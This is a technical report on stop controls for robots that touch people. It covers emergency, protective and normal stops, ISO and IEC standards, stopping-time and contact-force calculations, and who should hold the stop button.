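# Who Can Stop a Robot That Is Touching Someone: Emergency Stops, Safety Standards and Authority over Embodied AI

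## What a stop control is and who might hold it

A stop control is anything that can stop a machine, such as a red button, a switch that a worker squeezes, or a sensor that is triggered when something comes too close. On most machines, the person who operates the control is also the person nearest the danger, or nobody is near it. But when a robot feeds, lifts, guides or massages someone, that person may have no stop control, while somebody a metre away has one.

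Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic Safety*, describe an example from a workshop on dancing with robot arms. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, with prostheses off, while colleagues tested a recorded movement. A second person watched the arm with a hand over the emergency stop button. The arm rose, changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. When it was close to the left thigh, the second person pressed the button and the arm froze with a loud clunk. The dancer had drawn both arms in and glanced at the second person a few seconds earlier.

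In this report, "the person in contact" means anyone whom a robot touches, holds or carries, or who wears one. Whether that person should have had the stop button depends partly on what the button does, and controls called "stop" do quite different things.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

An emergency stop is one that a person triggers by hand to end a present or imminent danger, and it stays on until someone releases it. The red button in a workshop is the standard example. A protective stop comes from a safety function, usually without a human decision, as when a robot arm halts because its touch-sensitive cover detects someone's elbow. A normal stop is the ordinary end of a task, as when a feeding robot finishes serving a meal and parks its spoon.

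Regulators strictly separate emergency stops from protective devices. *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a note from the European Commission's working group on machinery, classifies pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as protective devices, not emergency stops, so a machine that has them still needs a button. By the same distinction, a robot that reliably halts whenever it bumps into someone still lacks an emergency stop if it has no separate control for one.

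The normal stop is harder to classify. It carries no safety claim in the sense used here, but in its guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, the European Commission expects operators to be able to use it when a machine malfunctions. Where a machine has no emergency stop, the normal stop must be visible and quick to reach, even for people who do not know the machine.

None of this settles what happens to the robot's power. The electrical standard EN 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories on exactly that point, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists them in a line each:

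- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Pull the plug on a desk fan and the blades coast to rest in their own time.
- Category 1 slows the machine under power and cuts the power once it is still. A robot arm brakes along its path, comes to rest, and only then do its motors go dead.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. An arm holding a cup of water stays where it is, with the motors bearing the weight.

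The general standard on emergency stops is *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under this standard, an emergency stop must be either category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment.

A category 2 stop cannot serve as an emergency stop, but it can serve as a protective stop if a safety function monitors the standstill. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a category 2 "monitored standstill" in its technical manual. Sensors detect a person, the robot halts with its power on, and any movement during the halt triggers an immediate stop. The robot may restart by itself once the sensors confirm that the space is empty. *Stop Category*, a reference page by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for any shutdown in case of danger and confines it to changes of operating mode, which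 is too narrow for robots that share a space with people.

### Controls that work by letting go

A stop button works only if someone presses it. Two other devices let the robot move only while someone keeps operating them.

A hold-to-run control keeps a machine moving only while the user's signal continues. ABB's *IRB 6400R*, an industrial robot manual, gives nearly the same definition, taken from an earlier ISO robot standard. An electric car window that rises only while someone presses the switch works this way. So does the hand-guided robot in OSHA's manual, which supports a heavy box while a worker steers it onto a truck and moves only while the worker presses the control.

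An enabling device is a hand-held switch with three positions that permits a robot to move but does not command it to. The robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may do either. The usual example is a programmer who stands inside a robot's working area to teach it a path, using a handset with the switch built in. According to OSHA, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres a second during this teaching.

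Both devices stop the robot when the operator's input ends, so it halts if the operator faints or drops the handset. A push button cannot offer this protection. The drawback is that someone has to hold on for the whole task.

### Latching and reset

An emergency stop device latches, which means its mushroom-shaped head stays down after the person pressing it lets go. A person resets it deliberately, typically by twisting or pulling the same button. Until then, no start command has any effect on the movements that the button halted. The reset itself must not restart those movements, which requires a separate start command.

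ISO (2006) made manual reset and mechanical latching compulsory for emergency stops only in the second edition of its standard, which replaced the 1996 edition. No such general rule applies to protective stops. A protective standstill, for example, can end automatically when people leave the area. A robot touching someone will therefore stay stopped after an emergency stop until a person decides otherwise, but after some protective stops it can resume once its sensors give a clear reading.

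### What an ISO standard is, and when it binds

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and experts on more than 250 technical committees write its standards. Each national member decides which committees to join and how actively to take part. According to ISO, all members then have three months to comment and vote on a finished draft, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass. ISO sells the approved standards.

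ISO 13850 is a type-B standard, meaning that it deals with one safety feature across many machines. A type-C standard covers one kind of machine and takes precedence where the two differ. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, is a type-C standard with separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. Its introduction lists robot makers, the firms that install robots, and health and safety bodies as the groups for whom it is relevant. It mentions workers later, among others whom the resulting level of safety can affect.

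An ISO standard is voluntary, but it gains force when a law or contract refers to it. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to fit an emergency stop to most machines, and following the European edition of ISO 13850 is one way to show that they have done so properly. According to an ISO annex, once the EU has cited that edition in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the machine meets that particular legal requirement. A manufacturer can use another method, but must then show that the machine complies without relying on that presumption. In the United States, OSHA's *Robotics* page lists no federal workplace rules specific to the robotics industry, only general ones that also apply to robots.

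### Why the emergency stop is a back-up

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure and does not let designers use it in place of guards or other safety functions. The reason, according to the European Commission's guide, is that an emergency stop does not itself provide protection. It works only after someone has noticed the danger, found the button and pressed it. A fence protects people even when nobody is paying attention, and so does an arm too slow and weak to injure them.

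OSHA's manual, following an industry method for assessing risk, gives the rule of thumb that safe design or safeguarding should be the primary protection against any hazard whose initial risk is medium or higher, rather than complementary measures such as emergency stops. By that rule, giving the user a stop button does not make a dangerous care robot acceptable. The user is the person most exposed, though, and may still need the button, since the Commission credits emergency stops with preventing some accidents and making others less severe.

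Within its supporting role the function has to meet strict conditions. Under ISO 13850:

- A single human action must be enough to trigger it.
- It must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode.
- It must not get in the way of other protection, such as the release of a trapped person.
- It must stop the hazardous movement without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do anything further.

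Designers must also ensure that a person can decide whether to press the stop control without having to think about what pressing it will cause. This is fairly easy with a lathe but very difficult with a robot that is halfway through lifting someone out of bed. A user who suspects that pressing the button will make the robot drop them has a reason to hesitate.

The scheme exempts hand-held or hand-operated machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. As an example of the second kind, the Commission gives a machine that could stop faster only by losing its stability.

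The openly published clauses of ISO 13850 that bear on placement deal mainly with the "span of control", the part of the machinery that a given button stops. This is normally the whole machine. Designers who divide the machine into several spans must consider how much of it is visible, whether people can recognise a hazard, and who is likely to be exposed to that hazard. The detailed clause on the device itself is in the paid text.

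The Commission's guide is free and more concrete. The number and position of emergency stop buttons depend on the size of the machine, the number of operators, and where the workstations and danger zones are. If both of an operator's hands might be caught, a foot pedal or a bar that another part of the body can push may be better than a button. Most controls belong outside the danger zone, but the emergency stop is a named exception, and designers may need to put extra stops where people could be trapped. This exception matters more than the rule for someone a robot is feeding or lifting, because that person is in the danger zone for the whole task.

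### Who might be holding it

At least six kinds of people may have a stop in hand while a robot touches someone.

- The person in contact feels pressure or pain before anyone else can see it, but may be unable to see the arm or free a hand.
- A trained operator knows the machine. The programmer with the enabling device is operator and exposed person at once, which is the simplest arrangement there is.
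- A caregiver or clinician knows the patient, and may have both hands busy with the patient.
- A spotter has the job of watching and pressing. In the dance workshops two people had this role, one for each robot.
- A remote operator drives or supervises the robot from elsewhere and depends on a communication link. The Commission singles out lost or incorrect signals as a particular hazard of wireless control.
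- A bystander has no role in the task but may be the only other person in the room. The Commission counts bystanders among the people whom a machine can endanger, and OSHA wants risk assessments to consider passers-by.

Several of these people can hold a stop control at once, so giving one to the person the robot is touching does not require taking one from the caregiver.

### Reach, ability and authority

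Whether any of them can really halt the robot comes down to three separate questions.

Whether a stop device is within reach depends on the position of a person's body when they need it. Someone lying on the far side of the bed cannot reach a button on the robot's base, even if the robot has passed every inspection of its emergency stop.

Can this person operate it? A button in the lap is within reach of someone who lacks the strength to push it down. Design choices that help one user can shut out another: a collar around the button prevents accidental presses, and it may also keep out a hand that cannot aim well. (The Commission's working group regards a full collar as unacceptable in principle, unless tests show that it suits the purpose.)

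In the sections that follow, stop authority means the recognised right to halt a robot without another person or the robot's own software being able to refuse. Machine safety guidance is fairly clear about conflicts between people. The Commission's guide gives stop controls priority over start controls, so one operator's start command cannot cancel another's stop. Where a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others except for their stop controls, so an operator at any position can still stop the machine. OSHA's manual has a similar idea, the "single point of control", under which only the control source that initiates a motion can control it.

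Whether a stop control can override the robot's software depends on the kind of stop, which the user can't tell from the label. A true emergency stop overrides all other functions. A "stop" button in a phone app, or the spoken word "stop", may be only an input to the robot's ordinary program, which can fail to recognize it, queue it behind another task or reject it.

People tend to forget that authority over a stop includes the power to reset it. ISO requires the reset to be an intentional human action but does not specify who must perform it. If a user presses the button and a caregiver twists it back and restarts the robot ten seconds later, the caregiver has followed the sequence correctly.

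## From button press to standstill, and why a press comes too late to prevent a contact injury

Even if the person in contact has a stop button, can press it and is allowed to, the robot still needs time to stop. A signal has to travel from the button to whatever cuts or controls the motor power, and then the arm has to lose its speed. The length of this delay determines which injuries a press can prevent, and these are rather few when the robot is already touching someone.

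### The circuit behind the button

Engineers divide a stop circuit into detection (the button), evaluation (a controller that works out whether the signal means stop) and reaction (the parts that halt the machine). Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, quote the failure rates of a Siemens emergency stop circuit that follows this pattern:

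| Part | Hardware | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button with two channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors (heavy-duty switches in the motor supply) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole circuit | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

A press changes the signal on both channels. The input module compares them, so it can detect a fault in one, such as a contact that has welded shut. The controller then switches off its outputs, which opens the two contactors and cuts power to the motors. This is a category 0 stop. If one contactor sticks, the other can still break the supply.

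A failure counts as dangerous if it would leave the machine running when someone demands a stop. These figures exclude faults that halt the machine unnecessarily. The total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours of operation. At that rate, if 15,500 of these circuits ran day and night, about one would fail dangerously each year. This meets performance level e, the highest reliability grade for a safety function.

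These rates are calculated from component data and depend on the method used. For the same circuit under a different standard, IEC 62061, Ding and colleagues give a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 70% higher, mainly because the contactors' rate rises fivefold. On either figure, the electronics are very unlikely to be why a press fails. But the figures cover the system only as far as the contactors, so they exclude worn brakes and cases where the person cannot reach the button.

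### Where the time goes

A reliable circuit can still be slow. Ding and colleagues broke down the response time of their test cell, where a humanoid robot moves small cubes beside a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side of the cell, triggers the stop when somebody enters.

- The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds.
- The safety controller and its input module take 19 to 50 milliseconds.
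- The wireless link to the robot adds 30 to 39 milliseconds.
- The robot's computer needs 5 to 20 milliseconds to handle the command.
- The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill.

The electronic steps before the mechanical stop take 65 to 120 milliseconds in total. The mechanical stop takes far longer, and the worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds.

This is a slow example because a humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, but a fixed arm can also take a while. The UR10e, a robot arm for work beside people, has safety presets that cap its stopping time. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists a cap of 300 milliseconds for the second strictest preset and one second for the loosest.

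### Stop buttons without a wire

A person in a bed or a wheelchair may find a wireless button much easier to keep at hand than a wired one. But if the button transmits only when pressed, the robot cannot distinguish an unpressed button from one with a flat battery, because neither sends a signal.

The solution is for the button to transmit continuously and for the robot to stop when it receives no valid signal. The relevant standard is IEC 62745, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the electrical counterpart of ISO. It distinguishes an active stop, in which the hand-held unit sends a stop signal, from a passive stop, which happens because no valid signal arrives (IEC, 2017). A passive stop can occur when the unit goes out of range, its battery dies or there is radio interference.

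A signal is valid only if it passes an error check and carries the address of the robot's own receiver, so a neighbour's handset cannot keep the robot running. There are two permitted ways to meet the error requirement. One is to show that fewer than one corrupted message in 100 million would pass the check, even on a channel that corrupts one bit in every thousand. When the signal comes back, the machine must not resume hazardous movement until someone takes a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again.

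Ding and colleagues tested this by cutting the link to their humanoid in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Part of the delay comes from the watchdog, a timer that triggers the stop if no valid message arrives within a set limit, which was up to 192 milliseconds in their cell. A shorter limit would stop the robot sooner, but brief, harmless interference would also halt it.

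A stop button in a phone app is not normally an emergency stop, because a touch screen lacks the required mechanical latch and the phone may be locked or showing something else when the user needs it. IEC (2025), a draft second edition on which voting closed in February 2026, is stricter. Each wireless safety function would have to survive a single hardware fault, and the system would need a manual stop on a control device provided specifically for that purpose. A phone with one processor and one touch screen would have difficulty meeting either requirement.

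The robot's own computer can have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues run the software that receives the stop command on their humanoid's ordinary commercial computer, so they claim no safety rating for it. A manufacturer could still usefully add an app that halts the robot when the phone stops sending a signal. Both that app and a purpose-built wireless button should supplement a proper emergency stop. According to a note in the IEC draft, an emergency stop on a wireless control must not be the machine's only one.

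### How distance buys time

Factories have a standard way to allow for slow stops, which is to keep people far enough away that the machine has halted before they reach it. The standard for this is ISO 13855, and its long-standing formula is

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get before the safeguard detects it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 2,000 millimetres a second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for someone walking.

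For a light curtain that detects anything at least 30 millimetres thick, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. If the robot stops within 150 milliseconds of the beam being broken, the distance is 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 millimetres, so the curtain must stand at least 43 centimetres from the danger. With the humanoid's worst case of 1.1 seconds and a person on foot, K × T alone is 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of its 3 by 1.5 metre workspace.

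The 2024 edition expands the formula to S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that DDS is the new name for C, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. A slower stop still requires a longer distance.

When a robot feeds, lifts or massages someone, the distance S is zero by design, so no stopping time greater than zero satisfies the formula. The standard isn't really written for this case, since Pilz gives a minimum of 100 millimetres for S. ISO (2024) also excludes safeguards that people can move closer to the hazard by hand, such as a two-hand control on a cable, and a stop button in a patient's lap can be moved just as easily.

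In the dance workshop, the second person's button press worked because the arm was still a few centimetres from the dancer's leg, and the robot needed only part of that distance to stop. Once a robot is touching someone, any further movement toward them before it stops presses into their body.

### A clamped hand at 250 millimetres a second

Researchers have measured how much a body can give before it hurts. In 2016, ISO published force limits for contact with robots in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It models each part of the body as a spring with a certain stiffness and sets a maximum force for it. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the values. For hands and fingers, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre.

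These contact limits are still current. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO carried them over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq also gives 140 newtons for the hand in the new edition, and notes that the annex is informative, which means it is guidance and not binding.

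Now suppose that a robot presses a hand flat against a table at 250 millimetres a second. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives that figure as the highest setting ISO 10218-2:2025 allows for "reduced speed", so this is a robot in its slow mode. Suppose also that the motors are strong enough to hold that speed whatever is in the way. Dividing the force limit by the stiffness gives the depth to which the robot can press before it reaches the limit, and dividing that by the speed gives the time:

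| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Depth at the limit | Time at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 1.9 mm | 7.5 ms |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 5.6 mm | 22 ms |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.9 mm | 3.5 ms |

For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO allows at least twice the force it allows for longer ones, which gives 280 newtons for the hand. The robot in the example reaches that force after 15 milliseconds. Even the electronics in Ding and colleagues' test cell, which took at least 65 milliseconds to send the motors a stop signal, would have been too late.

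The limits mark the onset of pain or very slight injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes these two thresholds as the point where pressure turns into pain and the point where swelling or a small bruise appears. So 7.5 milliseconds is the time it takes to reach the limit, not to crush the hand. But the force in this example keeps rising by almost 19,000 newtons per second, and after 75 milliseconds it would be ten times the limit. The spring model is no longer realistic by then, but it would also be unrealistic to assume that the hand is unharmed.

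### How far to trust the calculation

The least realistic assumption is the unstoppable motor. ISO's own formula drops it and treats the arm as a coasting mass that the hand has to bring to rest. The arm's energy of motion goes into squeezing the hand, so ½mv² = F²/2k, where m is the effective mass of the arm, v its speed, F the peak force and k the stiffness of the hand. The highest safe speed is then

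v = F / √(k × m)

The UR10e has about 30 kilograms of moving parts. ISO lets designers count half of that, 15 kilograms, as the effective mass when the arm carries no load. Using these figures, Svarny and colleagues calculated top speeds of 0.26 metres a second for the 280-newton limit and 0.13 for the 140-newton limit. The same formula gives a peak force of about 265 newtons when an arm coasts into a clamped hand at 0.25 metres a second. The force passes 140 newtons after about 8 milliseconds and peaks at about 22. Cutting the motor's power therefore limits the force but hardly changes the time available.

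Whether the body part is clamped makes a much bigger difference. In ISO's model, a free hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and moves away when the robot hits it, so the same arm at the same speed produces only about 52 newtons. This is why ISO distinguishes "quasi-static" contact, in which a body part is trapped, from "transient" contact, in which it can recoil. A person lying on a mattress or strapped into a lifting harness may be closer to the trapped case even when nothing has gone wrong.

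Other simplifications can make the formula too strict or too lenient. Flexible joints and padding slow the rise in force, while a sharp edge concentrates the force on a small area, which is why ISO has separate pressure limits. Svarny and colleagues compared the formula with 2,250 measured collisions and found that in some settings a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and stay within the force limits. In some of the slower collisions, though, the UR10e hit as if its effective mass were 60 kilograms rather than the calculated 12.5. They conclude that installers have to measure forces on site, for which ISO (2023) has published test methods.

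The main study behind the pain limits tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, according to Zanella and colleagues. Frail or very old people may well feel pain sooner. The scope of ISO 10218-2:2025 singles out places the public or non-working adults have access to (ISO, 2025), so nobody should simply copy the standard's numbers into a care home.

### How fast a person can press

In a laboratory, someone who expects a signal and has a finger resting on the key typically takes around 200 milliseconds to react. Reaching a button 30 centimetres away takes another 150 milliseconds at 2,000 millimetres a second, the hand speed that ISO 13855 assumes. In the roughly 350 milliseconds before the button goes down, the robot in the example travels almost 9 centimetres, although it reaches the limit after less than 2 millimetres.

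Real people will usually be slower. ISO 13855 assumes a fast hand because it is designed to protect people who reach towards a danger, so applying that speed to someone reaching for a button underestimates the time they need. Their first movement may not be a press. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which unexpected robot motion startled people into involuntary movements. People in those experiments quickly got used to the robot, but that helps little when the robot does something new.

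The exact figures for human reaction time and hand speed hardly matter, however. A hand moving at 2,000 millimetres a second covers only 15 millimetres in 7.5 milliseconds, so even someone with no reaction time would have to start with a finger almost on the button. An enabling device removes the need to reach, because the user only has to let go or squeeze. The user still takes 200 milliseconds to react, and the robot moves 5 centimetres in that time.

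A robot would have to move extremely slowly for a press to come in time. If reacting, pressing and stopping take half a second in total, the robot can stay under the limit for a clamped hand only by moving at about 4 millimetres a second or less, which means taking more than four minutes to cover a metre.

### Sensors that stop the robot automatically

An automatic protective stop leaves out the person's reaction. There are several ways for a robot to detect that it has hit something.

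**Joint torque sensors** measure the twisting force in each joint. The controller calculates the expected force from the arm's weight and motion, and attributes any difference to contact. A common version of this method, the momentum observer, tracks the arm's momentum to avoid calculating acceleration from noisy measurements. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) describes a robot leg that located contacts along its length to within a few millimetres, with force errors below 0.2 newtons.

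**Motor-current limits** are cheaper because they need no extra sensors. A motor draws more current when something resists it, so an unexpected rise suggests a collision. Friction in the gears also changes the current, so light contact is hard to detect.

**Pressure-sensitive skins** detect touch directly. Svarny and colleagues tested AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of airtight pads under slight pressure. Squeezing a pad raises the pressure inside and triggers a stop. A puncture lowers the pressure and also triggers a stop, just as losing the signal from the wireless button does. The pads responded to forces of about 2 to 8 newtons, far below any pain limit.

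When the skin was switched on in the tests, the UR10e began to stop as soon as something touched the pad, before the hard surface underneath made contact. Otherwise, it began to stop only after its own sensors had detected the collision. When the dummy hand was free to slide away, the padding cut the peak force by about 40% whether the skin was on or off. That fits an impact that is over before braking has any effect. If a stop triggered at first touch comes too late to lower the peak force, a stop triggered by a person pressing a button will too.

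In trapped contacts, the automatic stop reduced the peak force, but the reduction depended heavily on the kind of stop. Compared with a bare arm, the peak fell by 10% when the skin triggered the UR10e's ordinary protective stop and by 56% when it triggered the emergency stop, although the controller reacted about equally fast in both cases. Torque sensing did not guarantee low forces either. On another arm, the KUKA iiwa, the torque limit triggered a category 0 stop, but the force could still reach nearly 400 newtons without padding.

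Padding works because it gives the robot some distance in which to stop before the force gets too high. The AIRSKIN pads can compress by up to 16 millimetres, with a stiffness of about 3 newtons per millimetre. By the same arithmetic as before, such a pad increases the time to reach the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand from 7.5 to roughly 70 milliseconds. That is long enough for a fast automatic stop to help, but too short for a person to intervene.

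### Misses and false alarms

Each of these sensors needs a threshold low enough to detect gentle contact but high enough that the robot doesn't halt whenever friction or a jerky movement looks like a collision. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) surveys the detection methods and finds that those based on a model of the arm need extensive modelling and threshold tuning, and are sensitive to noise. Some researchers have trained neural networks to replace the hand-tuned thresholds, in some cases without torque sensors.

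Cameras can give a warning before contact, but they make mistakes too. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) tested a system that predicts collisions less than a second away. The system correctly flagged 185 dangerous frames and raised false alarms in 190 of 40,104 harmless ones. Because collisions are rare, even this low false alarm rate of 0.47% meant that about half of the alarms were false. The system also missed some dangerous frames, often because it had no estimate for the approaching object.

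Contact detection is harder to use on a robot that is supposed to touch people. A skin that triggers a stop at 2 newtons is useless on the part of a massage robot that does the massaging. Designers have to raise the threshold there or switch the detection off. With a raised threshold, the sensor detects only force that is too high for people in general, so it can miss force that is wrong for a particular person that day.

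### What a press can still do

A hand-operated stop is still better than any sensor at ending contact that has gone on too long, that the person does not want or that is getting worse. For example, a massage robot might press on a shoulder with a steady 60 newtons, which is well below the limits for most of the body, so no force monitor would react. If the shoulder is bruised, only the person lying there knows that it hurts, and pressing the stop helps even if it takes a full second to work.

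The same goes for force that builds up slowly. If the massage robot increases its force by 10 newtons every second, the person has eight seconds before it reaches 140 newtons, and a one-second delay adds only 10 newtons. The force on the clamped hand rose by 10 newtons in about half a millisecond.

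## What ISO 10218 gives the worker beside an industrial robot

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, so it largely determines which stop controls a factory worker gets. A worker teaching a robot a new movement holds a switch that stops the robot if the worker lets go or squeezes harder. Someone assembling parts beside a robot that is running its program may not have such a switch, and depends on automatic protection and on where the integrator, the firm that installed the robot, put the emergency stop.

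### One part for the arm, one for the job

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces, the program and the equipment around the arm. Manufacturers mainly apply Part 1 and integrators apply Part 2. As Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), an employer who buys an arm and sets it up without outside help must apply Part 2 as well. That employer also decides where the stop buttons go.

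Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the group of experts behind the 2025 edition. She writes that most of the group's 160 members came from industry, and others from testing laboratories and universities. According to ISO, employees' representatives such as trade unions could also take part, but she does not mention any.

The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), the specification with the force limits. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. In a collaborative application, the robot and a worker share a safeguarded space for at least part of the robot's sequence. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can injure someone if it holds a knife, so a robot sold as a "cobot" is not necessarily safe at a particular workbench.

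The EU cited both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, IBF Solutions reports, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to comply with the Machinery Directive. ANSI, the American standards institute, offers a free preview of Part 2 with the contents list, introduction and scope, but the clauses on emergency stops and control stations are in the paid text. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) gives the US price of the new edition as $244.

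### Emergency, protective and normal stops on a robot

According to IBF Solutions, every application must have an emergency stop that ends all hazardous functions of the machine, so a spinning tool has to stop as well as the arm. The button is usually on a control station, which ISO defines as an enclosure with controls that switch functions on or off. It can be a fixed panel or a hand-held pendant. Whoever is nearest can press the button. Part 1 also includes ISO 13850 in its requirements, so the rules on latching and on overriding other functions apply to robots too.

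A robot may stay powered for a moment after someone presses the emergency stop. On the UR10e, the arm Svarny and colleagues used in their collision tests, the button triggers a category 1 stop, which keeps the arm on its planned path while it brakes. If a worker's hand is in that path, the arm can keep pushing against the hand until it stops moving. Only a fault or a breach of a safety limit triggers a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately.

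A protective stop is automatic and covers less than an emergency stop. It has to end only the hazardous functions that the protective device is meant to control, so a scanner might halt the arm and leave a separate conveyor running. On the UR10e, the ordinary protective stop is category 2, which leaves the arm under power.

The 2025 edition also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as the one at the end of a shift. The robot must stop safely, without dropping its load. According to IBF Solutions, one aim is to keep people from using the emergency stop for everyday stops. A normal stop control within reach could also help a worker who finds the robot's touch unpleasant but does not consider it an emergency.

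### What the performance levels imply

The 2011 edition required performance level (PL) d for safety-related controls in general. Part 2 now sets a default level for each safety function. IBF Solutions lists the following four. The failure rates come from ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety controls, which defines the levels.

| Safety function | Compulsory? | Default level | Dangerous failures allowed |
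|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Yes | PL c | Fewer than 3 per million hours |
| Protective stop | Yes | PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Reduced speed | Yes | PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |

IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative, but ISO's contents list marks it as normative, meaning part of the requirements. A designer can still choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

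ISO 10218 therefore allows the hardware behind an emergency stop to fail up to three times as often as the hardware behind a protective stop. That makes sense if the automatic stop is the main protection and the button is the back-up. The enabling function also depends on a person's hand, but its default is PL d, so the lower requirement for the button does not mean that ISO considers all hand-operated controls less important. A programmer standing next to the arm may have no fence or light curtain for protection, and so depends more on the enabling switch.

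In practice, the difference between PL c and PL d matters little to someone whose hand is trapped. Even at the highest failure rate PL c allows, a circuit in continuous use would fail dangerously about once in 38 years, and the Siemens circuit described earlier has a failure rate about 400 times lower. Neither level covers whether the trapped person can reach the button.

Part 1 sets lower safety requirements for the weakest robots. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains that a robot's class, I or II, depends on its moving mass, maximum force and maximum speed. According to IBF Solutions, Class I robots usually need only PL b because they are too weak to be a significant hazard. Most industrial robots are in Class II.

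### Why enabling switches have three positions

An enabling device is for a worker who must stand within the robot's reach, usually to program it. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a 1977 Japanese survey in which a third of robot injuries involved programming. Erroneous robot movements caused half of those injuries.

This switch can stop the robot without cutting its power. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes a pendant that leaves the power on and the brakes off when the worker lets go of the switch. Epson's *Enable Switch*, which covers a similar pendant, calls the released, middle and fully squeezed positions "home", "enabling" and "panic". Epson designed the switch to skip the enabling position on the way back from panic, so relaxing a tight grip does not let the robot move again.

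Older switches had two positions and stopped the robot only if the worker let go. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* attributes the change to three positions to many people's instinct to hold on tighter in danger, particularly to something they expect to protect them. Its evidence is "studies and anecdotal information". A note in the American robot standard, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, mentions tests in which people either let go or held on tighter. *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, from the switch maker IDEC, adds that nobody can predict which way a startled person will react.

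Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of the squeeze. In *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2015) had people steer a robotic exoskeleton by a handle so that a laser point followed a path. Sometimes the exoskeleton suddenly pulled away from the path, and people's grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back. When people chose to change direction themselves, they pushed about 0.3 seconds before their grip changed. Tran and colleagues conclude that the body reacts to a robot's unexpected movement before the person consciously acts.

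*Grip force control under sudden change of friction* reports a similar reaction in 20 people holding an object. When the load on the object suddenly rose, they tightened their grip after a median of 192 milliseconds. When the load fell, they took about 463 milliseconds to loosen it.

When a robot pulls on something a person is holding, the person grips harder to stop it slipping, and these experiments are a good guide to that response. They are less useful for predicting what a worker will do with a pendant, because the robot does not pull on it and a startled worker might well drop it. The three-position switch stops the robot whether the worker squeezes hard or lets go, so designers do not need to know how many people do each.

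If a worker freezes with the switch half pressed, it still lets the robot move, so the worker depends on the robot's reduced speed and on the emergency stop. Collins measured how long the hand takes to reach the emergency stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched a robot that sometimes moved erratically. When it did, they had to take their fingers off a touch pad on the pendant and press the button. Moving the hand from the pad to the button took 0.11 seconds on average with a large button on the front and up to 0.17 seconds with a small one on the side.

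Those times exclude noticing the fault, and the men had practised 20 presses and expected the robot to malfunction. Even so, a robot moving at 250 millimetres a second travels roughly 3 to 4 centimetres while the hand moves to the button.

The enabling switch can also fail. The one that Universal Robots supports has two channels, like the emergency stop button described earlier, and the controller allows their signals to differ for only one second.

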